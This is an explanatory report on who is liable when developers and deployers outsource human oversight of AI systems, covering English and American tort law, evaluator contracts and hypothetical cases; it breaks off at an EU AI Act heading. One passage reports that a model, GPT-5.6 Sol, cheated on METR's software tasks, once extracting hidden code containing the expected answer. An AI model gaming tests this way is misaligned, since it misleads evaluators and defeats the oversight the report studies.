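# Who is liable when the human oversight of AI systems is outsourced

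## What does it mean to outsource the human oversight of an AI system?

Human oversight of an AI system means people watching what the system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. The companies that build AI systems (developers) and the organisations that use them under their own authority (deployers) do some of this work with their own staff. They hire outside firms for much of the rest, including reading conversations, checking decisions, taking over when a system gets stuck and testing new models before release. In this report, an overseer is any outside firm hired for such work, and the hiring company is the developer or deployer that pays it. When an overseer fails and somebody is harmed, the developer, the deployer, the overseer or the person who clicked "approve" may be liable for the loss, and if none of them is, the injured person bears it.

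The term "human oversight" appears in legislation, including the European Union's AI Act, but is not always explained. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) draw on psychology, law and computer science to offer a working definition. They define oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people must monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely or less severe. They expect several people, and often several organisations, to share the work, so the definition allows some of it to be contracted out.

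Outsourcing can easily separate monitoring from intervening. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring requires the right information and the ability to notice and correctly interpret the warning signs in it, while intervening requires authority, skill, willingness and a workable action to take. A contract can remove any of these. The client may withhold the system's logs, the vendor may set a quota that leaves ten seconds per case, or nobody may have built a way to escalate. The overseers are then responsible for preventing harm without the means to prevent it, and everyone else wrongly believes the system is under control.

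### What companies contract out

Some overseers work while the system is running. Their staff respond to help requests from the system or take over from it. The best-known example is remote assistance for driverless cars. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* cites press reports that hundreds of workers in India remotely kept the apparently automatic checkout at Amazon Go shops running. This kind of oversight can prevent harm, but staff may have very little time to act.

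A much larger workforce works after the system has responded, reviewing its outputs, flagged conversations, and the images and text that users upload. The firms that supply these workers are called review vendors. *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 2026) uses internal documents to describe at least hundreds of contractors who rate the images that Microsoft's Copilot chatbot edits for its users. The contractors see the user's request, the uploaded photograph, including any faces, and the result. Many of the requests are sexual, and one contractor described them as "dubiously consensual". Reviewers are instructed to trust their intuition about which of two edits looks better, and their job does not include flagging or vetting offensive content.

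It is doubtful whether this counts as oversight. It does not meet the definition above, because its goal is picture quality rather than risk, and a reviewer who recoils at an image has no assigned way to act on it. From the outside it looks like oversight, because people are contracted to examine an AI system's outputs in volume, and a company could truthfully tell a regulator that people review its chatbot's images. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes work that is closer to oversight. OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and criticise the replies, partly to reduce the chatbot's sycophancy, which lawsuits have linked to several suicides. Even there, the reviewers' ratings improve later replies but do not help the user whose conversation they are reading.

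Evaluators and auditors test a system, or examine a company's safety practices, and report what they find. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) separates three terms that people in this field tend to blur. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines evidence to assure others that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. By the paper's demanding definition, which requires deep access to non-public information, no one was yet auditing the most advanced AI developers at the end of 2025.

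Outside evaluation of AI systems already exists. In November 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-release tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, a new model from Anthropic. METR judged the model a substantial step above an earlier one, Fable 5.1, on tasks whose results a computer can check. It relied mainly on one programming task, plus a questionnaire and an interview in which Anthropic supplied the information. Neither paid the other, but they agreed that METR would write the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR would sign off on the final text. A few days earlier, METR had published a report on the company itself, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For that report, Anthropic gave METR far more internal information and kept the right to redact whatever was not public. METR could state its broadest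 conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### Who has a contract with whom

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot's developer brings in an evaluator to test the model's medical accuracy and publishes the evaluator's summary. A chain of clinics then licenses the chatbot to answer patients' questions about their medicines. The clinics pay a review vendor to read every answer that mentions a dose before the patient sees it. The vendor passes the night shift to a subcontractor in another country, which engages reviewers by the hour. One night a reviewer approves an answer with a dose ten times too high, and a patient follows it.

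| Parties | Usual contract between them |
|---|---|
| Developer and deployer (the clinics) | A licence or terms of service |
| Deployer and review vendor | A services agreement with prices, speed and accuracy targets |
| Review vendor and subcontractor | A subcontract, which the deployer may never have read |
| Subcontractor and individual reviewer | Employment, or freelance terms |
| Developer and evaluator | A testing agreement, usually with confidentiality terms |
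| Patient and deployer | Terms of service or a contract for care |
| Patient and vendor, subcontractor, reviewer or evaluator | None |

The hiring company can be at either end of the first row. Here the clinics hired the reviewers and the developer hired the evaluator, but a developer that runs its own chatbot may do both. Real chains can be longer and harder to see. AWU-CWA and TechEquity say American data workers are employed through "complex webs of contractors". Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators generally work under one-off confidential contracts whose terms regulators and the public seldom see. For example, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account because the company had shared sensitive information.

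The situation in the last row of the table causes most of the legal difficulty. Generally, only the parties to a contract can sue on it, so the patient may have a contract claim against the clinics but not against anyone further along the chain. Many injured people have no contract claim at all. For example, a woman whose photograph a stranger uploads to an image editor has no contract with anyone in the chain.

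### Missed errors, wrong approvals and false assurances

Oversight can fail in ways that look alike from the patient's bed and differ a good deal in court.

A missed error is one that no overseer picks up. For example, a chatbot gives the wrong dose, and either the software fails to route the answer to a reviewer or the reviewer is watching forty conversations and never looks at this one. Nobody has made a decision about the answer, and courts are generally slower to hold someone liable for failing to act than for acting badly, so a claimant will need to show that the overseer had taken on the job of watching.

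A reviewer who wrongly approves a dose has made a decision with the dose on the screen, and a log probably records their name and the time. That makes the failure easier to prove, but it also makes the reviewer the most visible person involved, whatever their quota or training was like.

A false assurance causes harm when someone else relies on it. The evaluator reports that the model is accurate on medical questions, the clinics buy it because of the report, and the model gives the patient a fatal answer that the evaluator never saw. The report may even have been correct when it was written. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers change their systems so often that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

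Readers can also take more assurance from an honest report than it offers. Financial auditors call this the "expectations gap", because the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud when the auditor has promised only reasonable assurance. AI evaluators try to prevent this misunderstanding with disclaimers. When METR (2026) reported on Claude Opus 5.5 after ten business days of access, it wrote that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that it had not tried to assess the model's alignment, roughly whether the model pursues the aims its developer intends. A customer who hears only that "METR tested it" will miss both points. Test scores can also mislead. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had run in the same setup, in one case by extracting hidden code that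 contained the expected answer. The result depended so heavily on how METR treated such attempts that the score alone would have meant little.

### Why companies buy oversight from outside

Companies usually outsource oversight to cut costs, handle volume, cover more languages, or gain expertise or independence. Only expertise and independence are reasons to expect better oversight than the company could provide itself.

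Cost is the most obvious reason to outsource oversight. A survey of 160 US data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity found a median wage of $15 an hour. About 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training, and more than half of those given estimated completion times felt the estimates were often too short for accurate work. A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but low pay, inadequate training and too little time are what one would expect when buyers choose on price.

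When a large volume of work requires many reviewers, a vendor can recruit and dismiss them faster than its client can, but this does not make each reviewer more careful. A vendor can also arrange coverage of other languages more cheaply and quickly. A reviewer who reads Burmese will catch things in Burmese that an English speaker cannot, but that person would catch the same things if the client employed them directly.

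Companies also outsource oversight to get expertise they may be unable to develop themselves. A specialist evaluator sees models from several developers and can recognise in one a fault it has met in another. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by British and American government institutes that found safety problems, which developers then fixed before release. Independence matters too, because a developer has a conflict of interest when it decides whether its own product is safe enough to sell. Its internal safety staff may come under pressure to sign off in time for a launch, and they risk more personally by refusing than an outsider does.

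An outsider can do this, at least if it does not depend on the client. Brundage and colleagues concede that evaluators at present rely on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Several of the group also work for organisations that carry out or promote such assessments, which gives them an interest in the case for outside review. The case still seems sound, but it supports hiring skilled outsiders who can risk annoying the client, not the ordinary review contract, where the vendor's people may know less than the client's staff and the vendor wants the contract renewed.

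### Negligence, from duty to contribution

Without a contract, the patient must rely on tort law, which compensates people for wrongful injuries whether or not they had dealings with the wrongdoer. Most claims about bad oversight would be for negligence, which means causing harm through a lack of reasonable care. The patient must prove an injury, a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and that the breach caused the injury. These are the terms of the common law, used in England, the United States and elsewhere. Countries with civil codes reach many of the same results through different rules.

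A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards particular people. The clinics clearly owe one to their patients, but it is much less certain whether the vendor or the evaluator owes one to a patient it has never met.

Breach means taking less care than a reasonable person or firm would have taken in the same position. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke adrift while its attendant was away. A party is careless if it omits a precaution when B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. If a second reviewer for dosage answers costs the clinics $20,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $5 million injury by one percentage point, the reviewer prevents an expected loss of $50,000 a year, so leaving the reviewer out is careless.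 Courts seldom make this calculation explicitly, and they also consider what others in the trade do. For advanced AI, there is little trade practice to consider. Brundage and colleagues describe the standards of care as unsettled and recommend audits partly because an audit would let a company show, before any accident, that it had been careful. That is a real benefit, but a company might pay for an audit just to have this evidence, without caring what the audit found.

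Causation requires that the harm would not have happened but for the breach, and that it is close enough to the breach for the law to count it. Because the chatbot made the original mistake, the patient must usually show that careful review would more likely than not have caught it. If even careful reviewers catch only 40% of errors like this one, the patient would probably have received the wrong dose anyway, and the claim over the review may fail, however careless the review was. A claim about a particular bad review is therefore harder to win when human review works poorly in general. The patient would do better to argue that the clinics should never have relied on such a weak check.

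A hiring company can also owe damages for an overseer's carelessness even if it did nothing wrong itself. It may be vicariously liable, which means liable for another person's wrong because of its relationship with that person. Or its duty may be non-delegable, which means it remains liable even after handing the work to someone else.

Several parties are often at fault for one injury. Suppose a patient's loss is $1 million and a court puts 50% of the blame on the clinics, 30% on the vendor and 20% on the developer. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $1 million from the clinics, who can then claim $300,000 from the vendor and $200,000 from the developer in what is called contribution. If the vendor has no money, the patient is still paid in full, and the clinics and developer cover the vendor's share. Many American states have limited joint and several liability.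 Where each party owes only its own share, the patient would collect only $700,000 if the vendor had no money. Contribution is normally available only from a party that was itself liable to the patient. If the court decides that the vendor owed the patient no duty of care, the clinics cannot claim contribution from it and can recover only what their contract with the vendor allows.

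## When is a company liable for the mistakes of overseers it hired?

Under the common law in England and the United States, a company is not normally liable when an independent contractor it hired carelessly causes harm. An independent contractor is a person or firm that runs its own business and is paid to produce a result, and most review vendors and evaluators fit that description. English courts have followed this rule since *Quarman v Burnett* in 1840. The American version is in section 409 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a non-binding summary of case law by the American Law Institute that judges often follow. The Third Restatement keeps the rule in section 57.

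The rule makes sense for a householder who hires a roofer, who knows more about roofs, chooses the ladder and can include the cost of insurance in the price. It makes less sense for an AI developer that hires a review vendor, because the developer usually knows more than the vendor about how the system fails, and it decides how much time and information the reviewers get.

A company is generally not liable for the mistakes of an independent contractor, but courts allow exceptions. An injured person can try to show that the overseer was in effect the company's employee, that the company itself was careless, that it owed a duty it could not delegate, or that it presented the overseer's staff as its own. Legislation adds further duties in some industries.

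Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool that labels chest scans as suspicious or clear. The hospital sends every scan, with its label, to an outside review firm, whose radiologists work from home and confirm or correct the label. The contract allows them ninety seconds per scan. The tool labels one patient's scan as clear, and a radiologist at the firm confirms the label after a glance. Eight months later, another hospital finds a tumour that a careful reader would probably have seen on that scan. The delay has made the patient's illness much worse. The firm may be liable to her, but she has never heard of it and it may have little money, so she sues the hospital.

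### Was the overseer really an employee?

An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it hired and trained them. English courts first ask whether the relationship between the company and the wrongdoer is employment or something close to it, and then whether the wrong was closely enough connected with that relationship. When a reviewer misreads a scan, the connection is easy to establish because reading scans is the reviewer's job, so the dispute is over whether the relationship is employment or close to it.

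For some years it looked as if companies might be vicariously liable for outside contractors too. In a 2012 case about abuse by members of a Catholic teaching order, Lord Phillips listed five reasons why employers are liable for their employees' wrongs. The employer is more likely to have money and insurance, the employee acts on its behalf, the work is part of its business, it created the risk by assigning the work, and it has some control over the employee. The Supreme Court later held the prison service liable for a prisoner's carelessness in a prison kitchen, and a county council liable for abuse by foster parents. Neither the prisoner nor the foster parents had a contract of employment, so a claimant could argue that a company was also liable for a contractor if enough of the five reasons applied.

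The UK Supreme Court's *Barclays Bank plc v Various Claimants* (2020) ended this. Between 1968 and about 1984, Barclays and a bank it absorbed sent job applicants, many of them teenagers, to a Newcastle doctor, Gordon Bates, for a medical examination. The bank booked the appointments, told the applicants where to go and supplied a report form with its name at the top. Bates saw them alone in a converted room in his house, and some 126 claimants alleged that he had sexually assaulted them. Bates had died in 2009 and his estate had already gone to his heirs, so the claimants sued the bank.

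The trial judge and the Court of Appeal held the bank vicariously liable for any assaults the claimants could prove, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Bates had plenty of other work and took a fee for each report rather than a retainer. He was also free to refuse an examination and no doubt carried his own insurance, according to CMS's *Supreme Court finds employers less likely to be vicariously liable*. Lady Hale compared him with a window cleaner or an auditor. She asked whether the wrongdoer was running his own business or was in a relationship akin to employment, and held that Lord Phillips's five reasons could help only in doubtful cases. The Supreme Court kept to this approach in a 2023 case about a Jehovah's Witness elder.

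The facts of *Barclays* closely resemble outsourced oversight. The bank hired an outsider, Bates, to check people, gave him its own form to fill in and relied on his answers, and none of that made it liable. An evaluator that tests models for several developers, or a review vendor with many clients, is in much the same position as Lady Hale's auditor. A vendor with a single client is a harder case, particularly if its staff spend all day in the client's software, follow the client's manual and cannot turn cases away. The court accepted that the outcome might have been slightly different if the bank had paid Bates a retainer and obliged him to take whoever it sent.

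English law also allows two companies to be vicariously liable for the same worker. In *Viasystems* (2005), a fitter's mate carelessly flooded a factory while working for a subcontractor that had borrowed him on a labour-only basis. The Court of Appeal held both the subcontractor and his employer liable. One judge relied on both firms' ability to control him. The other asked whether he was so much a part of both businesses that both should be liable for his negligence. Reviewers who work the client's shifts and take daily orders from the client's managers seem to be in much the same position as the fitter's mate.

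American courts put more weight on control. The Restatement (Second) of Agency gives a non-exhaustive list of ten factors for telling an employee from a contractor, and judges weigh them differently. *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability* (Van Loo, 2020) reduces the modern test to whether the hirer can monitor the contractor, give instructions during the work, and punish, usually by ending the relationship. Technology makes all three easier. Courts have often found that taxi companies lacked control over their drivers, but when passengers sued Uber over assaults by drivers, several judges sided with the passengers on control, at least in the early stages. They pointed to Uber's constant contact with drivers by smartphone, its limits on refusing rides and its use of passenger ratings. A review platform that times every decision, scores each reviewer and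 locks out those who fall below a target has very similar tools.

The patient with the missed tumour would probably lose on this ground. Her radiologist works for a firm that serves forty hospitals, draws up its own rotas and bears its own losses, so the firm is a contractor in either country. The hospital sets the ninety-second limit, but a customer can specify a service without becoming the employer of everyone who provides it. She would have a much better claim if the firm had lent the hospital radiologists who worked the hospital's rota under its head of radiology.

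### The company's own carelessness

A company can also be liable for its own carelessness, even if the overseer was a contractor. Sections 410 to 415 of the Second Restatement set out the main American examples. A hirer is liable for harm caused by its careless orders to the contractor (section 410). It is liable if it does not take reasonable care to choose a competent contractor, either for work that is risky unless done well or to perform a duty the hirer owes to others (section 411). It is also liable if it keeps control over part of the work and uses that control carelessly (section 414). The other sections deal with special dangers, the inspection of repairs, and contractors on the hirer's own land. Sections 55 and 56 of the Third Restatement combine most of these rules into a general duty of reasonable care.

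Similar cases could arise in AI oversight. A developer might hire a vendor to read conversations in Burmese without asking whether anyone there reads the language. A deployer might keep control over which outputs the reviewers see and set the filter so that dangerous ones never reach them. A developer might remove a warning from an evaluator's report before publishing it.

Claims that a company chose a contractor carelessly rarely succeed in the United States. Van Loo describes a 1998 New Jersey case in which a company hired a contractor to haul asphalt without checking its licence, which was suspended, or its insurance, which it lacked. The driver ran a red light, hit a telephone pole and spilled hot asphalt onto another car, severely burning the person inside. The court refused to hold the company liable for its choice of contractor. On that reasoning, a company that picks a review vendor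 on price after reading its brochure probably faces little risk of liability. English law also makes a hirer liable for careless selection in principle, but the claimant has to show that a reasonable buyer would have chosen differently.

A claim based on careless instructions looks more promising, because the client often sets the pace of outsourced review. Many data workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey complained of too little time. If a vendor passes that complaint to its client in writing and the client keeps the same pace, the claimant has a document showing that the client knew about the problem.

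The ninety-second limit is therefore the patient's best evidence that the hospital itself was at fault. If expert radiologists testify that nobody can read a chest scan properly in that time, their testimony would show that the hospital's instructions required inadequate readings. She must still prove that the limit caused the miss. If the radiologist was watching football on a second screen, he might have missed the tumour even with ten minutes to read the scan. Her claim over the hospital's instructions would then fail, although her claim against him would be overwhelming.

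### Can closer supervision make a company more liable?

The more closely a company supervises its vendor, the easier it is for a claimant to prove control, which leads to liability. The company's lawyers may therefore have to consider advising it to supervise less. Van Loo cites the law and economics scholars Jennifer Arlen and Bentley MacLeod, who argue that this incentive makes the contractor rule backfire, because companies use contractors for the activities most likely to hurt people and then avoid controlling those contractors.

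In American cases, a company's liability has depended partly on whether it controlled the work or could supervise it. In 1996 the Missouri Supreme Court held that a jury could find that Shell controlled a petrol station, because Shell regulated its daily running and routinely inspected it. For over a century, American courts refused to hold cruise lines liable for careless doctors on board, partly because nobody on shore could supervise them. A federal appeals court abandoned that rule in *Franza v. Royal Caribbean* in 2014, reasoning that telemedicine now let the company supervise doctors from shore. The court noted that cruise lines advertised their telemedicine departments.

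A company can also become liable by discovering a problem and failing to act on it. In *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds* (2019), a student loan company's audit turned up signs that its outside debt collectors were making illegal phone calls, and the company did nothing. A federal appeals court held that a jury could treat this inaction as ratification, which means adopting someone else's act as one's own. A developer that samples its vendor's decisions, finds that reviewers approve nearly everything and changes nothing could face the same argument.

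Other courts have found that audits were not enough to make a company liable. In 1979 a Texas federal court agreed that annual audits gave the estate agency chain Century 21 "a certain amount of control" over a franchise, but found no agency because the chain had no power to direct the business. In 2010 an Indiana court refused to make a title insurer liable for an agent's wider activities merely because it had the right to audit the agent's accounts. The official comment on section 414 of the Second Restatement sets a similar test. A right to inspect progress, receive reports, make suggestions or stop the work is not enough for liability. The hirer must have kept so much control that the contractor is no longer free to do the job in its own way.

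On this evidence, a company can do a lot of useful checking without taking on much extra liability. It can put known errors in the queue to see who catches them, re-read a sample of approvals, and refuse to renew with a vendor that does badly. The risk rises when the company dictates shifts, scripts and time per case. Unfortunately, it may have to change those same things if the reviewers are rushed or badly trained.

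A company that avoids learning what its vendor does may also be liable, because courts generally consider what the hirer could reasonably have found out as well as what it knew. A federal court in Illinois did dismiss one claim in 2002 partly because the defendants had not known of their contractors' illegal activity. But another judge in the same district called a company's "ostrich-like approach" to its telemarketers "extremely troubling". A company that never checks its vendor also risks a claim that it was itself careless.

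Some invented figures show when the risk of liability discourages a client from supervising its vendor. Suppose the vendor's errors have a 4% chance each year of causing a $2 million injury, and a client that doesn't supervise closely would be liable for such an injury 30% of the time. The client's expected cost is $24,000 a year (0.04 × 0.30 × $2 million). If close supervision raises the chance of liability after an injury to 90% but cuts the chance of an injury to 1%, the expected cost falls to $18,000. If supervision cuts the chance of an injury only to 2%, the expected cost rises to $36,000, and the client saves money by not supervising closely even though more patients get hurt. Supervision that triples the client's chance of liability after an injury must prevent more than two-thirds of injuries to save the client money, even if the supervision itself is free.

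A&O Shearman's *AI liability* discusses a similar problem for software developers, who may take on a duty of care by issuing safety updates. The law firm thinks developers have only a weak incentive to withhold updates, because missing updates make an injury more likely and look bad if a court finds a duty anyway. This reasoning is fair, but it assumes that the precaution works well. A company has no incentive to avoid supervising an overseer if it is liable for the overseer's carelessness either way, because every injury it prevents then saves it money.

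### Duties that a company cannot hand over

A company with a non-delegable duty can hire a contractor to do the work, but it remains liable if the contractor fails to perform the duty. Lord Blackburn explained in the nineteenth century that the hirer may get the contractor to promise repayment, called an indemnity, but is still liable to the injured person.

The leading English case began at a swimming pool in Essex in July 2000, where a ten-year-old girl got into difficulties during a school lesson and suffered a serious brain injury. The swimming teacher and the lifeguard came from a contractor, Direct Swimming Services, and neither worked for the education authority. In the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the judges held that the authority would be liable if the teacher or lifeguard had been careless, and sent the case back for a trial of the facts. Lord Sumption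 wanted to stop "the exception from eating up the rule", so he confined it to cases with five features:

1. The claimant is a patient, a child or somebody else who is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant's protection, such as a prisoner or a care home resident.
2. Before anything went wrong, the claimant was already in the defendant's custody, charge or care, in a relationship from which a court can infer a duty to protect the claimant and not just to avoid causing harm.
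3. The claimant has no control over whether the defendant does the work itself or uses somebody else.
4. The defendant has handed over a function that is an integral part of its duty to protect, and the third party is exercising the defendant's custody or care, and the control that goes with it.
5. The third party was careless in performing that very function, and not in something incidental to it.

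He put dangerous work and dangers on the highway in a separate category, which he thought rested partly on arbitrary distinctions.

These features exclude much AI oversight. An adult who asks a chatbot for tax advice is not in the developer's custody or care, and neither is a stranger whose photograph someone uploads to an image editor. A school is much more exposed to liability if it has pupils use an AI tutor during lessons and pays a firm to watch the conversations for signs of self-harm. The children are in the school's care, they have no say in who watches, and keeping them safe is part of what the school has undertaken to do. A care home that hires a remote firm to respond to an AI fall alarm would be in a similar position.

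The duty covers only what the defendant has undertaken to do itself. Lord Sumption approved a ruling that the Ministry of Defence was not liable for a hospital it had paid to treat soldiers and their families, because the army had only arranged the treatment. He also approved *Farraj v King's Healthcare NHS Trust*, in which a hospital sent a tissue sample to an independent laboratory and was not liable for the laboratory's work. For Lord Sumption, the decisive fact in *Farraj* was that the hospital was not treating the person whose tissue was tested. That reasoning would not apply to the patient with the missed tumour, even though a laboratory that reads samples is very like a firm that reads scans.

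If the patient was under the hospital's care when it took the scan, this is her strongest claim in England. She is vulnerable, she did not choose the firm, diagnosis is an integral part of treatment, and the radiologist was careless in the diagnosis itself. The hospital could argue that a radiologist who works from home and never meets her is not exercising the hospital's care of her, but a court would probably ask what she relied on the hospital to do, which included reading her scan. If her family doctor had sent the scan to the hospital only for an opinion, her case would be much closer to *Farraj*. If the firm's courier had knocked her down in the car park, the hospital would not be liable for that incidental carelessness.

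English courts can find a non-delegable duty even where vicarious liability fails. In *Hughes v Rattan* (2022), the Court of Appeal held that the owner of a dental practice owed such a duty to patients treated there by self-employed dentists, although his relationship with the dentists was not akin to employment.

American courts have long imposed non-delegable duties on a different basis, for work that is inherently dangerous, such as digging trenches, or that carries a "peculiar risk". Van Loo gives the example of a case in which a car struck and killed a three-year-old girl as she crossed a street to an ice cream truck. The court found that the ice cream manufacturer did not control the smaller company that ran the truck, but it allowed the claim against the manufacturer because the manufacturer knew the danger of playing music and selling sweets to small children beside a busy road. The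 exception mostly covers physical harm, so it would rarely help someone whose loan an AI system wrongly refused. It would not obviously help the patient either, since courts do not normally class reading scans as dangerous work in this sense, although a misread scan can be fatal.

A claimant might do better under section 424 of the Second Restatement, which makes a hirer liable if a statute or regulation requires it to take specific safety precautions and its contractor fails to take them. California's model jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3713. Nondelegable Duty* (2025), is broader because the duty may also come from a contract or earlier cases. The judge decides whether there is a duty and tells the jury. The claimant must then prove that the defendant hired the third party for work involving the duty, that the third party breached that duty, that the claimant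 was harmed, and that the third party's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. The claimant does not have to prove that the defendant did anything wrong.

The notes to the instruction include a rule about car brakes that is about as close as ordinary tort law comes to outsourced oversight. When brakes fail and injure somebody, the owner has to show that nobody it hired to inspect or repair them, whether an employee or a contractor, was careless. Showing that it chose a good mechanic is not enough. The Judicial Council of California also quotes a court's explanation that such duties help ensure that there is a defendant who can afford to pay. If a regulation required a hospital to have a qualified person read every scan, a patient could argue that the hospital is liable for the carelessness of a reader it hired, just as the car owner is liable for the carelessness of the mechanic.

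### When the AI tool is wrong as well

The AI tool missed the tumour before the radiologist did, so the hospital may want to blame the company that built the tool. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, considered this situation in a legal statement on AI harms, drafted by the barristers Lavy, Munden and colleagues and published in July 2026. The statement is not binding law, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects courts to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026). According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

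The taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI tool. A tool is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a wrong for which someone else could be liable. A company can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses the tool carelessly, such as a hospital doctor who accepts its output without making the checks a competent doctor would make.

The final version also covers non-delegable duties, which the taskforce had left out of its draft. Its example is a National Health Service (NHS) hospital trust that buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) explains that this is because diagnosis is an integral part of the healthcare the trust has taken responsibility for providing. The trust can try to recover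 the money from the developer, either under an indemnity in the purchase contract or by claiming contribution under a 1978 Act.

The trust's liability is less clear if nobody was careless. A&O Shearman reads the statement as saying that the trust could be liable even after taking all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. That follows easily from *Woodland* if the developer was negligent. But a *Woodland* duty is a duty to see that whoever does the work takes reasonable care, and *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) accordingly describes the third party's negligence as a condition of liability. If a careful developer's well-tested tool makes a mistake that no one could have predicted, it is hard to say whose negligence would make the trust liable. In *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), Clyde & Co expects defendants to argue that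 where a clinician reasonably relied on a tool that turned out to be wrong, there was no breach of duty and the claim fails. That argument conflicts with A&O Shearman's reading in some cases, and no court has yet had to decide between them.

The patient with the missed tumour avoids this problem because a human being was careless. It is slightly odd that the hospital helped her case by paying somebody to check the tool. If it had relied on the tool alone, she would have had to argue about how the developer tested it, instead of proving a person's carelessness. The hospital would still be unwise to dismiss its reviewers, since the taskforce also thought that a professional who fails to oversee an AI system's outputs is likely to be negligent.

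### When the company passes the overseer off as its own

A company can be liable for a contractor's mistakes if it led people to reasonably believe that the contractor's staff were its own (American lawyers call this apparent agency). Under section 429 of the Second Restatement, if someone accepts a service in the reasonable belief that the hirer or its employees are providing it, the hirer is as liable for physical harm as if they were. The terms between the hirer and the contractor do not matter, because the customer could not see them.

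Much of the law comes from cases about hospitals. In *Gilbert v. Sycamore Municipal Hospital* (1993), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a hospital that presents itself as a provider of emergency care can be liable for the mistakes of a doctor who is a contractor, unless the patient knew or should have known that the doctor was one. The patient must also have relied on the hospital, which she does if she looks to it for care rather than to a particular doctor. The court in *Franza* allowed passengers to bring the same kind of claim against a cruise line.

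Suppose the patient with the missed tumour received a letter on the hospital's paper saying that "our radiologists" had reviewed her scan and found nothing wrong. In many American states, that would give her a good claim against the hospital under apparent agency. The claim would be much weaker if she had signed a form that told her, in words she could understand, that an outside firm would read the scan. The hospital could protect itself from such claims by improving its form without improving the reading of scans, but the form would not release it from a non-delegable duty. In England, patients in a hospital's care have less need of apparent agency because they can usually rely on *Woodland* instead.

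AI companies create similar appearances when they promise that "our safety team" reviews reports of dangerous conversations but leave the work to a vendor, or when a customer asks a chatbot for a human and gets a contractor who answers in the company's name. Van Loo mentions a 2014 case in which a court let a claim against a company go ahead partly because telemarketers had said they were calling on its behalf. The UK taskforce similarly thought a court would probably treat a chatbot's statement as the business's own if the business presented the chatbot as speaking with its authority.

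Apparent agency only helps people who relied on the appearance that the overseer worked for the company. It doesn't help someone defamed by a chatbot, or hit by a driverless car while a remote assistant looks elsewhere, because that person had no belief about who employed the overseer.

### How much protection does outsourcing really give?

Van Loo thinks large companies have much less protection from liability for their contractors than lawyers commonly say. The usual summary is that a business is not liable for its contractors except in special circumstances, but he thinks these exceptions have multiplied so much that the summary is misleading. Part of his evidence is that companies increasingly use technology to control their contractors, as in the Uber and cruise ship cases. He also points to legislators and regulators, who have made companies responsible for their contractors without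 waiting for courts to find that the companies controlled the contractors.

The US Food and Drug Administration treats an outside laboratory that tests drugs as an extension of the manufacturer's own plant. Federal rules make trucking companies liable for accidents that their contract drivers cause. Financial regulators have the power to pursue the call centres and other firms that serve banks, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau pursued the banks, winning enforcement actions against each of the four largest over their service providers' conduct.

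These examples come from some of the largest industries in the country, but they are weaker evidence about an injured person's chances in court. A regulator's penalty gives a bank a reason to watch its call centre, but does not by itself give a customer a right to damages. In many of the technology cases, the court decided only that a claim could go forward, and Van Loo does not count how often such claims eventually succeed. He also relied on courts deferring to regulators' readings of unclear statutes, a practice the US Supreme Court ended in 2024.

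The Deepwater Horizon oil spill, another of his examples, is difficult to interpret because BP paid largely for its own mistakes. The Environmental Protection Agency secured about $19 billion from BP and $1.4 billion from Transocean, the contractor that owned and ran the rig. A court had found BP reckless and put 67% of the fault on it.

Van Loo concedes that courts and legislatures have sometimes limited liability for the acts of others. In *Meyer v. Holley* (2003), a mixed-race couple said that an estate agent had refused to sell them a house because of their race. The US Supreme Court declined to read a non-delegable duty into the Fair Housing Act, which left the couple with claims against the agent and his company, neither of which had enough money to be worth suing. Amazon has also sometimes avoided liability for accidents involving its delivery contractors, although it sets their destinations,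 deadlines and routes and tracks them by app.

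## What does legislation require of a company that contracts out human review?

Most laws that require a person to check an AI system's decisions let a company hire outsiders to do the checking, but the company remains responsible to the regulator for the checks. The laws differ on what counts as a real check, and few entitle a person harmed by a bad check to compensation.

Suppose a French retailer uses an AI system to shortlist or reject job applicants, and pays a review vendor in Portugal to check each rejection before it goes out. The reviewers see the system's score and a short summary, but not the full application, and each handles about 900 rejections a day. The contract cuts the vendor's fee if it overturns more than 2% of the rejections. One reviewer approves the rejection of a well-qualified woman who scored badly because she had spent two years caring for her father.

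### Does the EU's AI Act allow an outside reviewer?

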